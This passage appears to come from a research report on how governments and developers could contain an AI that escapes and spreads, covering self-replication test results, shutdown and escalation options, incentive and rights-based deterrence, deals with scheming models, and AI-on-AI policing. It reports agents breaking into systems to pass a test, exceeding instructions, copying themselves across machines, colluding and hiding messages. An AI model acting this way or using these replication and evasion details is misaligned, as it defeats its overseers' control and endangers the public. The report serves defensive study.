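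Nolan identified only these two leading developers that had revealed a pause by 2 September. Some observers credited the employees' letter for both pauses. The timing fits, but each company had just suffered an embarrassing incident and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to look careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

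OpenAI stopped again in late September. Condon reports that it had been reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI stopped twice in a few months, so it evidently isn't forced to race at every moment. But we can infer little about a long pause from two-week ones, because a company can make up two lost weeks more easily than a lost year.

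At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman later took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubted that all the leading developers would agree on one. They would have to decide how capable a model must be before the limits apply, and any threshold would hurt some companies more than others. Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective". Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, even when their purpose is safety, which is one practical reason to involve governments.

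Some people at these companies also see a danger in stopping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Willison quotes, argued in September that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, including protection "against rogue agents in real time". He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Better defensive AI could help remove a copy faster, and a developer could share the defensive AI with countries that respond slowly. But each new model trained for defence could itself escape, so the argument is strongest for models that developers can already contain.

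A joint pause would have to include every developer able to build a system that could escape and spread, because one escape is enough to start the problem. This is stricter than the requirement for removing copies, where the world can tolerate a few uncooperative hosts, but it applies to far fewer organisations, and most of them already know one another.

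## What could be done once a system had spread worldwide?

If defenders fail to remove an AI in enough places, copies of it could end up running on machines worldwide, many without their owners' knowledge. Governments would then have to track down the copies one by one or shut off networks and power supplies that everyone depends on. How close the world is to this depends on whether an AI can reach new machines, set up working copies there and keep them running without human help.

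### Can current systems spread by themselves?

In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) split self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and compute, copying out the model's weights, starting a copy on new compute, and keeping it running. On the 86 tests of *RepliBench*, five leading models completed many of the individual steps but posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. The tests were simplified, and AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

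A model can pass many such tests separately and still fail to combine the steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test of the whole process, in which a system had to create a working copy of itself on a device it could already use. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues made the task harder by requiring the agent to break into a deliberately insecure computer first. The Anthropic and OpenAI models in this test had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models went from 0 to 33 per cent in seven months.

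Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that needs only one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate trial, researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when they ended the trial.

The targets were easy because each computer had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the agent knew where to find it. On the real internet, an agent would have to search for machines that were vulnerable and had suitable chips, which are still rare. Air and colleagues consider this search the main obstacle. A low success rate alone would offer little protection, because an agent that succeeds 6 per cent of the time needs only about 17 suitable targets to leave one successor on average. Each copy took 30 to 60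 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure the researchers cite from the security firm Mandiant.

The shortage of suitable chips may not protect people for long. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic on cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. One small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps needed to spread but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the larger open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. In October, Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A system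 spreading this way might take days to double, but nobody could shut it down from one central point.

A model small enough to run on a television box is much less capable than the leading models, which still need expensive hardware. The systems that can hide most easily are therefore less able to outwit governments, although this advantage for defenders will shrink as small models improve.

An escaped system also has to survive once people start looking for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without permission at that time, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change as models improved. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts discussing the Palisade trials worried more about criminals using self-copying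 agents than about AI acting alone. But if a criminal lost control of such an agent, governments would still have to clean the machines it had spread to, just as if it had escaped on its own.

### Escalation and circuit-breakers

In a framework from May 2026, Gruetzemacher first asks whether people could regain control. Plans for stopping the system, removing it and recovering are useful only if regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. Measures such as manual cut-off switches at power stations could make it possible, though still very expensive, where it would otherwise be impossible.

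For the costly cases, he recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and escalation for adversaries. Circuit-breakers act automatically at a threshold set in advance, and people can reset them quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors have similar emergency shutdown systems. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Against an adversary, officials should take increasingly severe measures that need approval at increasingly high levels, and keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

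Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

| Class | What the danger justifies | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, limits on the speed of AI decisions, human approval |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying compute, responding jointly with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
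| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutting down systems in several countries at once |

The July break-in would be Class 0, since OpenAI could end it without outside help. Cutting the power to one data centre would also be Class 0. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases in which humanity is about to lose its power to decide its own future. As a rough rule, he would use a class of measures only when the AI threatens at least as much damage as the measures would cause. He also thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would cause a catastrophe.

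Officials can apply this framework only if they know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to others, and acknowledges that he says too little about coordination between countries. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled to identify their attacker, and it might be as hard to tell a hostile AI from a malfunctioning one. In an attack, a circuit-breaker that resets after an hour would let the adversary regain its machines. In an accident, waiting for authorisation to escalate would let the damage continue.

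If officials lift the restrictions too early, even a few surviving copies could multiply and spread again. Suppose a shutdown eliminates all but ten of ten million copies. If the survivors double every three days once the networks are back, there will be ten million again in about two months. An adversary could also prepare by leaving dormant copies on household devices. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. The surest method would be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment, but he doubts that governments would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. If the AI went quiet, officials would be strongly tempted to reconnect, because they could not easily tell whether it was hidden or gone.

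### An electromagnetic pulse

In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. He examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The most violent is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulses would induce high voltages in wires on the ground and could destroy the electronics the AI runs on, along with much of its power supply.

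One detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The AI might survive even an electromagnetic pulse. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls reduces its strength tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. Only setting off a real pulse would show how many computers would keep working. The electricity grid is more exposed, and damage to it would disrupt any AI that depended on it, along with every hospital and water system. People would also lose many of the computers and communications they needed to fight what remained of the AI.

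Without convincing warning, using an electromagnetic pulse against the AI would look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and they might retaliate before seeing the result. Officials would also have to disable nearly everything unless they knew which buildings housed the AI, in which case they would have less destructive ways to stop it. Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option.

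### Shutting down the internet

Governments could shut down the global internet to try to stop the AI from reaching new machines and keep its existing copies from coordinating. This would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine.

The easiest measure to organise would be disabling the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most websites would stay reachable for about a day. After that, an AI could still use the numerical addresses directly, so the shutdown would probably disrupt people, who rely on the names, more than the AI.

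The largest network companies could all stop sharing the routing information that other networks use to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and almost all of them would have to act together. A capable AI might also find ways around them through smaller networks.

The third method is to disconnect the equipment physically. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and disabling the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some of it. A complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers this physically impossible in the time available.

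None of these methods removes the AI, because copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached. People would also have to organise the clean-up without the internet. In the simple model of spread, a partial shutdown would achieve nothing if it halved the rate of copying but doubled the time defenders needed to find and remove a copy. A shutdown is therefore much more useful if the defenders have prepared another way to communicate.

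### Sending AI after the AI

The third option is to release specialised AI against the escaped system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the escaped AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the escaped system on infected machines and delete it.

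This could do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but it might create a second AI that nobody controls. Digital vermin would slow down other people's computers too, and have to adapt quickly enough to survive the escaped AI's attempts to remove them. Their designers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the escaped AI might find and use it first.

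A hunter/killer AI may need as much freedom to act as the escaped AI it is hunting, and restrictions that keep it under human control could make it lose. But governments could give it whole data centres, while the escaped AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines it had broken into. This advantage would shrink if the escaped AI had already taken over data centres.

Vermeer suggests combining the three options, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet to limit the escaped system's movements, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would also block a hunter/killer AI that travels over the internet. Gruetzemacher would use hunter/killer AI mostly to remove what remained after people had stopped the spread, because it does not cut off an escaped system's power, hardware or connections as directly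 as a shutdown does.

Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built it for this purpose. He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable. His study is preliminary and leaves out local measures and missile strikes on power stations and computing sites, so it does not show that every response would fail. But it is a strong argument against relying on one country to take a single drastic action. Governments that had planned together could take many smaller actions at once and do much less harm to bystanders.

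### Barriers based on mathematics and physics

Much of that planning would consist of making the world harder to attack. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that apply to any intelligence. No AI can carry out unlimited calculations or extract information that is not there.

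In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message without an AI called AIvan reading it. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move the keys offline, shield the equipment against stray signals, and use encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a superintelligence might find a way. Their last defence is a one-time pad, which does not rely on such problems.

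To use a one-time pad, Alice could shift each letter of the word STOP by its own random number of places in the alphabet, from 0 to 25. Bob has the same list of numbers and shifts the letters back. AIvan sees four letters that could equally have come from WAIT or any other four-letter word, because exactly one list of shifts turns each word into those letters, and all lists are equally likely. More intelligence does not help, since the coded letters contain no information about which four-letter word Alice chose. The method works only if Alice and Bob choose the numbers truly at random, use them only once and keep them secret.

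AIvan's remaining option is to steal the numbers or persuade somebody to reveal them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend splitting secrets among several people, so that an AI would have to persuade all of them. If it had an even chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions were independent, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one person would refuse and could raise the alarm.

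Gruetzemacher would extend the same approach to physical infrastructure. A mechanism built into robots' hardware would stop them working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Two people would have to prove their identity on site to restart a power station after an emergency shutdown. Governments would also monitor equipment that could be used to make dangerous pathogens, since many catastrophe scenarios depend on an AI gaining access to it. He wants experts to list every condition that must hold for people to regain control, then protect each one. He admits it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large task.

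### Routes that nobody has closed

A superintelligence would need only one route that the experts had missed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, points out that people have already defeated many of the proposal's recommended safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached equipment in Iran that had no internet connection. A one-time pad protects a message perfectly, but it does not protect the person who reads it or the machine that acts on it.

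The commentary also questions whether anyone could protect enough of the world in time. An AI could harm people through weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars. Improving their security could take years, while an AI might become superintelligent much faster. It might also discover new science and use it to build a weapon that present defences aren't designed to stop, as physicists did with the atomic bomb.

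Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim to make attacks take longer, need more resources and be easier to detect, so that people have time to respond, though they do not promise a perfect defence. Closing the easy routes can help even if others remain, because an AI forced onto an uncertain route risks exposing itself before it is strong enough to win. This argument is convincing for a moderately capable AI, or one that still depends on hardware people can reach. It is much weaker for a superintelligence with a reliable route that nobody has thought of, since defenders would have no reason to watch that route. Limits such as those behind the one-time pad apply to any AI, but they protect only the systems that engineers have built around them.

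The commentary still favours trying, because hardened infrastructure protects people no matter who built the AI or who is using it.

### Making a shutdown survivable

Governments could also prepare for the harm their own response would cause. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and power. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He knows of no state that has acted on their findings, however. Plans would have to cover less obvious problems too, such as losing the natural gas supply in a cold country in midwinter.

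Such preparations also let officials act on weaker evidence, because they reduce the cost of a shutdown. Suppose an AI threatens $5 trillion in damage and a shutdown that would prevent it costs $1 trillion. If officials weigh the cost against the expected damage, they should wait until they are at least 20 per cent sure of the threat. If stocks and backups reduced the cost to $250 billion, officials would need to be only 5 per cent sure, and could act much earlier, while there were fewer copies to remove.

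Stocks also determine how long a shutdown can last. If a city has food for three days, its government must restore deliveries within three days, even if the search for dormant copies is unfinished. Backups need to work without the systems that might be switched off. A medicine warehouse is of little use if pharmacists can order from it only over the internet, and a hospital generator eventually needs fuel from a supplier whose pumps may depend on the grid.

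These measures would also be useful in a storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so governments can justify paying for them without agreeing on how likely an AI escape is. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such spending "no regret" investment and stresses the need to develop tools and plans long before a crisis.

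## Could rewards, penalties or other AIs keep a system from trying?

An AI that expects to do better by cooperating has no reason to escape, even if the barriers around it are weak. Human societies rely heavily on this kind of restraint. A shopkeeper and a customer may disagree about religion and politics and still trade peacefully, because both gain from the sale and know the police would go after a thief. Institutions that can restrain people with different values might also restrain a misaligned AI.

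### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop had agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought it was more important that robots obey the law. He argued that someone who had to move to another country would look for work, cheap goods and safety from theft, and would hardly consult surveys of the inhabitants' values. For the same reasons, he wanted robots to be capable, productive and law-abiding. Once robots far surpassed people, humans would be like pensioners, who have little labour to sell and live on what they own. Hanson expected them to live comfortably if robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

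David Chalmers described a different ideal, in which people could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs built, would keep benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that enforcing contracts would be far easier and safer.

But pensioners have protections that humans might lack in a world of robots. Pensioners vote and have children, and the young expect to grow old. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the researcher Katja Grace asks whether law could hold without those protections. She describes law as a commitment by a large majority to side with the victim whenever a stronger party attacks a weaker one. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly win over most of that majority, and each person they approach may report them. The plotters would also set a precedent that could make them the next victims. These deterrents don't depend on kindness, so they might restrain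 AIs too.

This protection disappears if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI would need no allies. Grace also worries about a clear dividing line between humans and AIs, because plotters could then expect every AI to take their side, and robbing humans would set less of a precedent for AIs to rob one another. She would therefore like many different kinds of AI, plenty of trade between them and humans, and one legal system for all.

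### When an attempt is worth making

A simple calculation shows what law and other incentives would have to achieve. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at *W*, a failed attempt at *F* and continued compliance at *S*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. The AI does better by trying only if this is more than *S*, which means:

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

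With *W* = 100, *F* = 0 and *S* = 20, the AI tries if its chance of success is above 0.2. If people raise *S* to 60 by making compliance more attractive, it tries only if that chance is above 0.6. Other institutions change other terms.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on the threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and payments | Raise *S* from 20 to 60 | Rises to 0.6 |
| Penalties for a failed attempt | Lower *F* from 0 to −100 | Rises to 0.6 |
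| Making the prize less valuable | Lowers *W* from 100 to 50 | Rises to 0.4 |
| Containment, monitoring and policing by other AIs | Lower *p* | Stays at 0.2, but the AI is less likely to reach it |

Incentives become less effective as the AI's chance of success rises. To deter an AI with a 95 per cent chance of success by rewards alone, people would have to raise *S* to 95, almost the full value of winning. Penalties are even less effective, because the AI will probably never suffer them. With *S* at 20, a penalty would have to lower *F* to −1,500 to deter an AI with a 95 per cent chance, and to −7,900 at 99 per cent. Compliance is the better choice whatever the AI's chance of success only if it is worth at least as much as winning.

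The calculation also assumes that the AI weighs consequences and judges its chances correctly. An overconfident AI may try when doing so is against its own interests, and a malfunctioning one may not weigh consequences at all. But incentives can matter even for an AI with no interest in freedom. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were only trying to pass a test. An agent that kept to the rules on an impossible task could expect to score nothing, so *S* was close to zero. OpenAI could have raised *S* by giving credit for an honest report that the task could not be done.

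### Legal rights for AIs

Current law gives a misaligned AI little reason to comply. The AI is its developer's property, and a developer that discovers the misalignment will want to retrain the AI or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this puts humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

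| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains more by attacking, so both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither did. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because the AI already expects to lose everything if humans get their way.

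Giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while letting humans keep most of the value of the AIs' work, is a fragile remedy. Salib and Goldstein show this by changing one number. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AI obedient, humans must leave it more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans must also keep more than 3,000 for the arrangement to be worth more to them than leaving the AI alone. Together these shares exceed 4,000, but there is only 3,999 to divide. Even when there is enough to divide, anything the AI gains comes out of the humans' share, so the AI has reason to expect humans to withdraw the right later.

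Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. A single contract promising peace would be worthless, because the courts might not survive to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another bargain. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

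This result depends on how much an AI values later gains compared with earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. The figures are arbitrary, so this does not refute the proposal, but it does mean that trade would restrain only AIs that care enough about the distant future, unless the gains came quickly.

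Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can still trade with someone who is better than them at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 because her half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could spend more of its computing power on primes. The argument fails if the human workers use up the resource the AI is short of. An AI short of energy, for example, might prefer to do the maintenance itself, because humans need energy to live.

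Trade that benefits both sides does not guarantee peace. If cooperation is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. With these figures, staying peaceful is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

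There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. However, they recount how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy Jewish merchants to extort their property. Humans would likewise be a wealthy minority with little power of their own in the retirement Hanson imagines.

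### Deals with AIs that are too weak to win

Granting AIs rights would require new laws, but a developer could offer a deal to a particular model much sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can also expect a more capable model to replace it, quite possibly one with different goals. If *W* is 100 and *F* is 0, an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success prefers any deal worth more than 1.

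The developer would pay money into a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its word. The delay would also give the AI a reason to help humans stay in control, because a hostile successor might never pay out.

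The hardest problem is getting the AI to believe the promise. Suppose compliance is worth 20 to it without a deal, and humans promise to raise this to 60. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, *S* rises only to 40. To raise it to 60, they would have to promise 100, as much as the AI could gain by winning. Redwood Research suggests building trust by promptly rewarding the AI for smaller deals whose results people can check at once. Trustees outside the company would help too, since the AI would not have to rely on its developer to keep the promise. But researchers train models on invented facts, which gives an AI reason to doubt what it learns about a deal. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because by default it forgets the conversation while the humans remember everything it revealed.

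People would have just as much trouble trusting the AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests buying things from the AI that people can verify immediately, such as evidence of misalignment. A promise never to attempt a takeover is harder to buy, because people may not learn for years whether the AI meant it.

Whoever offers an AI a deal also needs the authority to make it. A company can offer money or computing time, but it cannot promise a share of humanity's future. One reader of the *Taxonomy* expected governments to take an "extremely grim view" of private talks with systems known to be misaligned. Governments could negotiate instead, but then a deal might come too late. If capabilities jump suddenly, a model that was easy to control might be replaced by one so powerful that it would refuse any offer people were willing to make.

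Whether a modest payment is enough depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cares about animal welfare, or about receiving high scores, might be satisfied with very little. One that wants as much of the universe as possible for its own purposes would accept a small payment only if it had almost no chance of winning. Deals are also a bad idea if people would find the AI's aims abhorrent. An AI may also pursue different aims in different situations, so an agreement made in one conversation might not hold in the next.

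Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer a small, guaranteed gain to a gamble on a large one. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root, so that a hundred times as much is ten times as good. If it could seize a million units by escaping, and would get nothing if it failed, a guaranteed payment of 10,000 units would deter it unless its chance of success were above 10 per cent. Given the same offer, an AI that valued every unit equally would try if its chance were above 1 per cent. Developers would still have to find a way to train this caution reliably, and the AI might lose it in new situations.

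### Could rights and payments help an AI escape?

Payments that a misaligned AI can spend freely are also dangerous, because it could use them to prepare an escape. An AI with property and the right to make contracts could legally obtain the money and computing power it needs to copy itself, perhaps through a cloud account in its own name. The *Taxonomy* notes that payments an AI can spend freely and use to gain lasting influence are the most likely to appeal to an ambitious AI, but also the most likely to help it take over. Forethought sees small payments as safer because they would add little to an AI's power, and people could credibly promise them because they cost little.

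Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make some AIs more dangerous, so they would attach duties to these rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it might have to disclose how it used its computing power. They also warn against giving AIs an unrestricted right to copy themselves. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could punish small violations with fines and serious ones by barring it from certain trades. These duties would help only while people could still detect violations and enforce the penalties. The duties would also treat AIs differently from humans, a kind of legal distinction that worries Grace.

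Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still reduce the risk overall. Rights, they say, make little difference to an AI that people can easily control, and none to an AI that can easily defeat people. They expect AIs between these extremes to come into conflict with people if the law stays as it is, so rights can only prevent or postpone that conflict. This follows from their model, which assumes that a capable, misaligned AI will attack unless people change its incentives. But if containment could hold such an AI, letting it own money and make contracts would give it new ways to escape. Rights therefore make more sense when containment is already likely to fail.

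In another of their examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI grew stronger and its chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it would demand at least 72 per cent, leaving humans with between 8 and 28. Peaceful bargains would still be possible, but their terms would get worse for humans as the AI gained strength. A sufficiently powerful AI might win without destroying anything, in which case no bargain could leave both sides better off than fighting.

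### AIs that police other AIs

People could also use AIs to catch or stop one that rebels. Barrett and Baum call this enforcement, as opposed to confinement. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has suggested a coalition of AIs strong enough to act against any single AI that seeks power. This resembles Grace's account of law, except that AIs would supply much of the majority's strength. Such a coalition could restrain an AI too capable for humans to catch by themselves.

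Such a coalition works best if its members decide independently. Suppose ten equally strong AIs watch one another, and a rebel needs at least five of the other nine to form a majority. If each has a 10 per cent chance of joining the rebel, independently of the others, the rebel gets its majority about once in 1,100 attempts. If the nine are copies of one model and all decide alike, the rebel succeeds once in ten attempts, and adding more copies would not change that.

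*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives shared models as one reason human institutions may work badly for AIs. Agents that seem separate may run on the same model and make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weak evidence. People can also copy an agent, replace it or give it a new identity, which makes it hard for the agent to build a reputation or suffer a lasting penalty. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations that operate agents responsible for what the agents do. He would also choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and have them record their judgements before seeing anyone else's.

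*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes building enforcement into the systems in which agents work. Its "governance graph" is a formal set of rules that specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized, and how people or other agents record and review the evidence. Rewards and penalties applied while the agents are running are meant to make following the rules their best option, so the system does not rely entirely on training to give them good values.

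A companion paper applies the framework to simulated markets, where agents that set prices may learn to collude at consumers' expense. Penalties could prevent this. For example, if collusion earns a seller an extra 150 and the fine is 500, collusion becomes unprofitable on average once monitors catch more than 30 per cent of cases. But an AI that thinks it can escape may expect to keep its gains and avoid the penalty, which sellers in a simulation cannot do. Success in a simulated market is therefore weak evidence that fines would stop an escape.

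AIs assigned to police other AIs may also join them. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents divided up markets without being told to, and others in which agents hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The July break-in is a larger example, and the agents that refused to join it did not stop the others. To police a group, an agent must not only refuse to join in but also raise the alarm or intervene, and people must have given it a reliable way to do so.

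### Why teams of agents checked less

Even agents that do not collude can be poor guards. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases but spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided up the work.

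With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the proportion of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 1 to 5 points for the two other models. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation but also attract many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to infer how safely a team will behave.

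Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The same pattern appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap there.

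Group chats did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In most cases, this brought the teams' results close to those of the single agents. Similar measures also worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

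The study covered only Claude models, and none of the agents was trying to cause harm, so it provides little evidence about collusion. But it does show that adding AI guards may not increase checking much. A hostile agent could exploit the same weakness by hiding a flaw in a part of the system that no other agent regarded as its job.

If one agent were in charge of safety, a rebel would need to corrupt or deceive only that agent. A developer could instead appoint two safety leads, built on different companies' models, and let either one stop the work. Restarting it would require human approval.
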